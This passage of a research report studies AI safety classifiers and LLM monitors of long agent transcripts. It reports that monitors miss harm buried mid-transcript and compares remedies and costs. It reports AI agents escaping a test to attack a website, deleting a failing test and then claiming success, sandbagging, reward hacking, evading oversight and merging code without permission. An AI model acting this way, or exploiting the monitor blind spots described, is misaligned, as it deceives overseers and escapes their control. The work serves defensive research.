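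For each harmful conversation, Liao and colleagues found the first harmful reply and made two training examples. The harmful example ends with that reply, and the harmless one ends with the reply before it. Both have the same characters, subject and tone, so a classifier can't use them to tell the examples apart. If the first reply in the conversation was already harmful, they made only the harmful example.

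They trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 such examples and tested it on 857 others. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of complete conversations. The table shows recall and false positive rates, most of them calculated from the reported accuracy and F1.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, given the 13 categories | 16% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on complete conversations | 80% | 46% |
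| Llama Guard 3, trained on cut conversations | 74% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |

Cutting the conversations reduced the false positive rate by 19 percentage points but also reduced recall by 6. Part of this change may only reflect a different balance between false positives and missed harm, and comparing recall at equal false positive rates would show how much. The test also favours the cut version, because the test conversations are cut in the same way.

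The false positive rates are high partly because every harmless example comes just before a harmful reply. Some of these examples may also be mislabeled, because the language model that labeled them checked each conversation for only one category of harm. A "harmless" example could therefore contain another kind.

The trained guardrail also improved on 1,391 real companion conversations, but much less. Training raised recall from 17% to 32% and the false positive rate from 3% to 8%, with both versions given the same categories. The trained guardrail still missed about two thirds of the harm, so it needs real examples in its training data, however its developers cut the conversations.

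### When history is worth its cost

Including the request when judging a reply is usually worthwhile. A 50-token question adds only a sixth to the length of a 300-token reply, so it takes little extra compute and causes little dilution. The main exception is a classifier trained only on replies, which needs retraining first.

To estimate how much longer histories could help, developers can take conversations that people have confirmed as harmful and count how many contain no message that the existing classifier flags. If the count is 2 in 100, history can add at most 2 points of recall, but if it is 40, history may help a great deal. These conversations need to come from a source other than the classifier's own flags, such as user reports or random reviews, because a sample drawn from those flags would leave out the cases the classifier misses.

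The gain then has to justify the extra false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks, and adding history raises recall by 20 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.1 points. The classifier catches 20 more attacks and raises about 100 more false alarms, or five for each additional attack. That trade is worth making to catch attempts to build a weapon, but probably not to catch mild insults, which people usually label the same way with or without the context.

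A system can save compute by reading the conversation history only when a running score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would send both the attack and the nurse's conversation above to a larger model at turn three, and that model could distinguish them by reading the earlier messages. If reading the history takes 20 times as much compute as scoring one message, reading it for 5% of messages doubles the total compute, while reading it for every message multiplies the total by 21. The system should also read the history at fixed intervals, such as every 20 messages, to catch attacks in which every message scores close to zero.

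## Monitoring long transcripts of AI agents

Rereading the history every 20 messages is practical in a chat, but an AI agent can take hundreds of actions on a single instruction, and its transcript can exceed 500,000 tokens. Most of those tokens are tool output, such as file contents, test results and error messages. A harmful command of 50 tokens would make up 0.01% of a 500,000-token transcript.

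People can't read this much, so developers increasingly use other language models to do it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI agents escaped onto the open internet during a test, and about 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They left roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, according to Semafor. METR (2026), the research nonprofit that investigated, had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

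Agent transcripts also contain the agent's own explanations of its actions. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that helped with the analysis, often uncritically accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. These explanations can mislead a monitor in a way that an encyclopedia article can't, because they include reasons to think the harmful action was fine.

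Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In one session, an agent asked to update some tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests. The report looks harmless by itself, so a monitor has to compare it with the earlier deletion. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of sessions and of agents evading oversight in another 2% or so.

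### What 800,000 tokens of ordinary work did to monitors

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that 18 language models became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on deliberately simple tasks such as copying a series of repeated words. Martin and Roger tested whether the same happens to monitors, using Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

They built two test sets. For the first, they took a clean transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and appended a harmful command to one of the agent's commands. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside web address or downloaded and ran a program from another. These attacks are obvious to anyone who looks at the line containing them.

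The second set used transcripts of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall, taken from a collection called MonitorBench. This harm is subtler, because changing security settings can be a legitimate part of an agent's work. Martin and Roger put clean Claude Code transcripts either before each MonitorBench transcript or both before and after it.

The monitor's prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. It listed the kinds of harm to flag, such as sabotage, deception and weakened security. Advice to be suspicious but balanced followed the transcript, along with descriptions of legitimate activities that the monitor should not flag. The monitor had to begin its reply with "true" or "false" to indicate whether the transcript contained any of the listed harms. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean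 transcripts.

With 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity in front of the MonitorBench transcripts, the models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. Recall can't be calculated from these multiples without the starting miss rates. For example, a monitor whose miss rate doubles from 20% to 40% still misses more than one whose rate rises thirtyfold from 1% to 30%. But since no monitor can miss more than 100% of harmful actions, one whose misses rose thirtyfold must have missed at most 3.3% at first, which shows that good results on short transcripts offer little protection.

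Martin and Roger also varied where the harm appeared in the transcript. Both the obvious commands and the firewall attacks were hardest to detect in the middle, especially for a model that answered without extended reasoning. With 500,000 tokens before a firewall attack and 100,000 after it, that model's detection rate fell to 5%. A monitor may flag up to 2% of clean transcripts by mistake, so this is not much better than flagging at random. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but far less.

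More reasoning usually raised recall, with two exceptions. GPT-5.4 did not benefit from a larger reasoning budget when the ordinary activity came before the firewall attack, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget it was given.

### How far the result carries over

The ordinary activity came from one author's use of Claude Code, and the harmful material came from elsewhere. In a real session, a harmful action would usually fit the work around it, so it could be harder to notice than an unrelated command at the end of a line. But the earlier work might also show signs of what the agent was about to do. Like the tests with pasted encyclopedia text, this test measures the effect of irrelevant context but not the benefit of relevant context.

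It is also unclear how much of the lost recall could be recovered by changing the threshold. The monitors answered only yes or no, and Martin and Roger did not measure false positives precisely. If long transcripts made a model less likely to flag anything, as happened with several guardrails, then prompting it to flag long inputs more readily would restore some of its recall. This would be easy to check with a monitor that gives a score from 0 to 100, because researchers could vary the threshold directly.

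All three models now have successors, and some newer models do well on agent transcripts overall. Hall and Thompson reran a test that METR built from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that people have reviewed and labelled. Their monitors included GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. These overall rates don't show whether the same models would catch a harmful command in the middle of 600,000 tokens. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts when given a prompt close to METR's original, so a monitor can fail when run on a new model for reasons unrelated to transcript length.

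### Limits that have nothing to do with length

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives how well any monitor could do with a single transcript. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor passes. Let *P*₁ be the probability that the monitor flags a harmful transcript and *P*₀ the probability that it flags a harmless one. Its balanced accuracy is

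½ (*P*₁ + 1 − *P*₀) = ½ + ½ (*P*₁ − *P*₀).

The total variation distance between harmful and harmless transcripts is the largest value of *P*₁ − *P*₀ that any flagging rule can achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.4, no monitor can exceed 70% accuracy. Giving the monitor more of the record can raise this limit but never lower it, for the same reason that more information never makes an ideal classifier less accurate, though actual monitors can fall far below the limit.

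Xu tested monitors on an assistant that several customers share. A user asks for a personal detail, and the monitor has to judge whether the assistant has given out another customer's information instead. If the assistant gives a plausible but wrong address, a single transcript contains no evidence either way, so the nine models tested scored about 50%. In the easiest version, the leaked value is the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type when the user asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the nine models averaged only 60.9%. In a related run, telling the models to check whether the value suited the question raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

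The models in this test, which range from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, but the gain from one specific instruction is large enough that developers should try adding one before paying for a bigger model. "Check whether any command sends data to an address the user did not mention" is a more precise task than "look for harmful actions", but somebody has to think of each check in advance.

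Detecting some harms requires a second run of the agent, however specific the instructions are. Whether an agent is sandbagging, for instance, depends on how it would have performed in other circumstances. In the customer test, models scored 50.4% when they only imagined a second run, and 90.0% when they received a real one together with a rule for comparing the two runs.

### Repeated checks, reminders and training

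Martin and Roger tried three remedies for the losses in long transcripts. The simplest was to run the monitor several times during the session, each time on everything up to that point. The monitor then reads a harmful action at least once while it is recent, before later activity pushes it into the middle. Running the monitor more often caught more attacks. To save compute, they also tried running it only at some of the actions, an approach that Anthropic describes in its report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

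This remedy helps when the extra text comes after the harm, but not when it comes before. In the test with 800,000 tokens of earlier activity, the firewall attack was already at the end of the input, and the models still missed it more often. Every extra reading also adds a chance of a false alarm, so a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts in one reading will flag more than 2% over 20 readings.

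The second remedy was to insert a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. The idea came from observing that models could identify the obvious commands when the transcript ended right after them. Reminders helped with those commands but not with firewall attacks that had 300,000 tokens of ordinary activity on each side. This is probably because a reminder draws attention to each action but doesn't explain why a particular change of settings is harmful, which may depend on the task and on several other steps.

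Reminders are still worth trying because they add little length. A 30-token reminder after each of 1,000 actions adds 30,000 tokens, or 6% of a 500,000-token transcript. The developer only needs to be able to edit the transcript before the monitor receives it.

As a third remedy, Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on inputs of 65,000 tokens. One training set consisted of real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks inserted. Training on this set greatly improved detection of the very similar commands in the first test set, but the improvement on firewall attacks was not statistically significant. The model had probably learned to spot commands that look out of place.

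The other training set consisted of artificial records instead of agent transcripts. One example was a log of company spending, with a policy on which employees needed approval for which transactions. Training on these records made the model slightly better at detecting the obvious commands but worse at detecting the firewall attacks. Using more varied records did not fix this. The first result shows that a model can get better at searching long inputs, so the losses are not a fixed limit of the technology. But a developer would need training examples as varied as the harm the monitor is supposed to catch.

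### What each schedule costs

Consider a session with 1,000 actions and 500,000 tokens, or 500 tokens per action including the tool's output. If the monitor rereads everything after each action, it processes 500 tokens, then 1,000, then 1,500 and so on. In general, if a transcript has *T* tokens and the monitor reads it at *m* evenly spaced points, the total is

*T* × (*m* + 1) / 2.

With 1,000 readings this is about 250 million tokens, and with 20 readings about 5 million.

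| Schedule | Readings | Tokens processed | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, once at the end | 1 | 0.5 million | Brief actions in the middle |
| Everything so far, after every action | 1,000 | 250 million | Subtle actions late in a long session |
| Everything so far, every 50 actions | 20 | 5.25 million | The same, and brief actions soon after a reading |
| Separate windows of 20,000 tokens | 25 | 0.5 million | Harm that depends on distant steps or instructions |
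| The same windows, overlapping by half | 49 | 1 million | The same, but fewer exchanges cut in two |

A monitor that reads the transcript once every 50 actions processes about 2% as many tokens as one that reads it after every action, but the agent can take up to 49 more actions after a harmful one before the monitor sees it. That delay matters little if the aim is to investigate afterwards, but it matters a lot if the operator wants to stop the agent before it does more damage.

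When a session doubles in length, a monitor that rereads the whole transcript every 50 actions processes roughly four times as many tokens, while one that reads separate windows processes only twice as many. Rereading a 13-million-token transcript at that interval would mean processing about 3.4 billion tokens, if a model could accept inputs that long.

Storing earlier computations makes rereading cheaper. Each reading begins with the same text as the last one, so the monitor processes only the newest part from scratch. Suppose a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one. Reading every 50 actions then costs as much as processing about 1 million new tokens, which is twice the cost of a single reading. Reading after every action still costs as much as processing 25 million new tokens.

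The monitor's written reasoning adds to these figures. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per reading, 1,000 readings produce a million tokens, compared with 25,000 for the separate windows. METR spent roughly $400,000 on this kind of analysis, or about $300 per transcript, although that sum also covered the agents' message board.

### Reading in windows

The simplest way to keep a harmful command from getting lost in a long transcript is to score the transcript in separate windows. In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 553 MALT transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens for sandbagging, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked version, the highest chunk score counted as the transcript's score.

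Of the cases the monitor missed when it read whole transcripts, chunking caught about 93% of those in which the agent deliberately left part of a problem unsolved, about 86% of those in which it pretended to be a weaker model, and about 45% of those in which it refused to do the work. Chunking raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Neither approach detected any of the 53 cases in which the agent reasoned about the task in an unusual way, or any of the 17 in which it gave up. Splitting a 150,000-token transcript into 20-message chunks may not help if the monitor doesn't recognise the behaviour.

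Most of these agents had instructions to misbehave, which may make the signs more concentrated. Windows also separate an action from the instructions that make it acceptable or harmful. Zhang found agents that merged code changes into a project's main version without authorisation. The command is the same with or without permission, and the permission may be 300,000 tokens earlier. Putting the user's instructions at the top of every window partly solves this. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, this adds 50,000 tokens over 25 windows, or 10%.

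A harmful sequence of steps can also cross the boundary between two windows. Overlapping the windows by half keeps short sequences whole in at least one window, but not harm that builds up over hundreds of actions. Martin and Roger's attacks were all confined to a short stretch of the transcript, and they expect harm spread across a whole session to be even harder to detect.

### Summarising before judging

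Summaries can help a monitor connect distant steps without rereading everything. If one model reduces each 20,000-token window to 500 tokens, a second model can review a session of 25 windows by reading 12,500 tokens. This takes little more compute than processing the windows alone.

The first model may leave harmful actions out of its summaries. If it keeps 80% of these actions, and the second model recognises 90% of those, the combined recall is 72%. A summary can also repeat an agent's false claim. The agent that deleted a test had already written its own summary, with a tick beside the tests it said it had converted, and a summarising model that accepts the agent's account would repeat the claim. Summaries for monitoring should therefore describe the commands the agent ran and their results, and keep the agent's explanations separate.

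AISI has published a tool that condenses transcripts. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model divides an agent's run into phases and labels the behaviour in each. The tool places these labels on a timeline, along with token use and the work of any sub-agents, and a reviewer can trace each label to the turns it is based on. AISI's post announcing the tool, *Transect* (2026), warns that the model's judgements can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers need to inspect the supporting passages.

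Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on an evaluation in which agents did AI research and generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed that the agents had concentrated on running things and writing up a manuscript, and had made little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. No 20,000-token window could have revealed this, because the finding is about something missing from the whole run. But a tool that helps people understand a run may omit a single 50-token command, so a developer who uses it for monitoring should measure its recall too.

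A more selective record may also work better than a longer history. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on attacks spread over several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes detected these attacks substantially better than monitors that only received more of the earlier code. Adding it to a group of monitors reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. Because nearly half were still missed, spread-out harm remains a weak point for this method too.

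A monitor can combine these approaches with a moderate amount of compute. It would check overlapping windows for brief harmful actions and read the full transcript or its summaries every 50 actions to find harm that spans several windows. For the 500,000-token session, the windows and full readings together take about 6 million tokens if no earlier computation is reused. When the monitor flags a window, a second model can check it against the user's instructions and any related steps.

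### What an evaluator should ask for

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, and another is that these monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. A single recall figure can't support the second claim, because recall depends on the lengths of the transcripts in the test.

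Suppose 90% of a company's sessions are short and 10% are 50 times as long. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in short sessions and 40% in long ones. Its recall averaged over sessions is 89.5%. But the long sessions contain about 85% of the actions, so if every action is equally likely to be harmful, the monitor catches only 48% of harmful actions.

Errors that vary with length can also distort estimates of how common misbehaviour is. Hall and Thompson consider current monitors extremely useful for such estimates, even though monitors set to catch nearly every case would also raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of 8,600 sessions contain misbehaviour, and a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags about 559 sessions, or 6.5%, and only a quarter of the flags are correct. The evaluator can recover the true rate by subtracting the false positive rate from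 the share flagged and dividing by the difference between recall and the false positive rate: (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%. But if recall is only 40% because the sessions are longer than those used to test the monitor, it flags 5.7%, and the same formula gives an estimate of 0.9%.

The evaluator should therefore ask for recall at several transcript lengths, up to the longest sessions the company's agents produce, with the harm near the start, middle and end. Every comparison should use the same false positive rate, say 1%, measured on clean transcripts of matching length. Keeping that rate the same at each length requires a monitor that gives scores, or enough versions of its prompt to reach the rate.

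A test that inserts the same 100 harmful actions at three positions in transcripts of 20,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million tokens would use about 490 million tokens if the monitor read each transcript once. With 100 actions for each combination of position and length, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is precise enough to detect losses as large as those Martin and Roger found. The company should report results separately for obvious commands, subtle changes and harm spread over many steps, because reminders and training helped with obvious commands but not with subtle changes. The test should cover the complete system with its actual windows, summaries and reasoning settings, and the company should repeat it whenever it changes the model behind the monitor.
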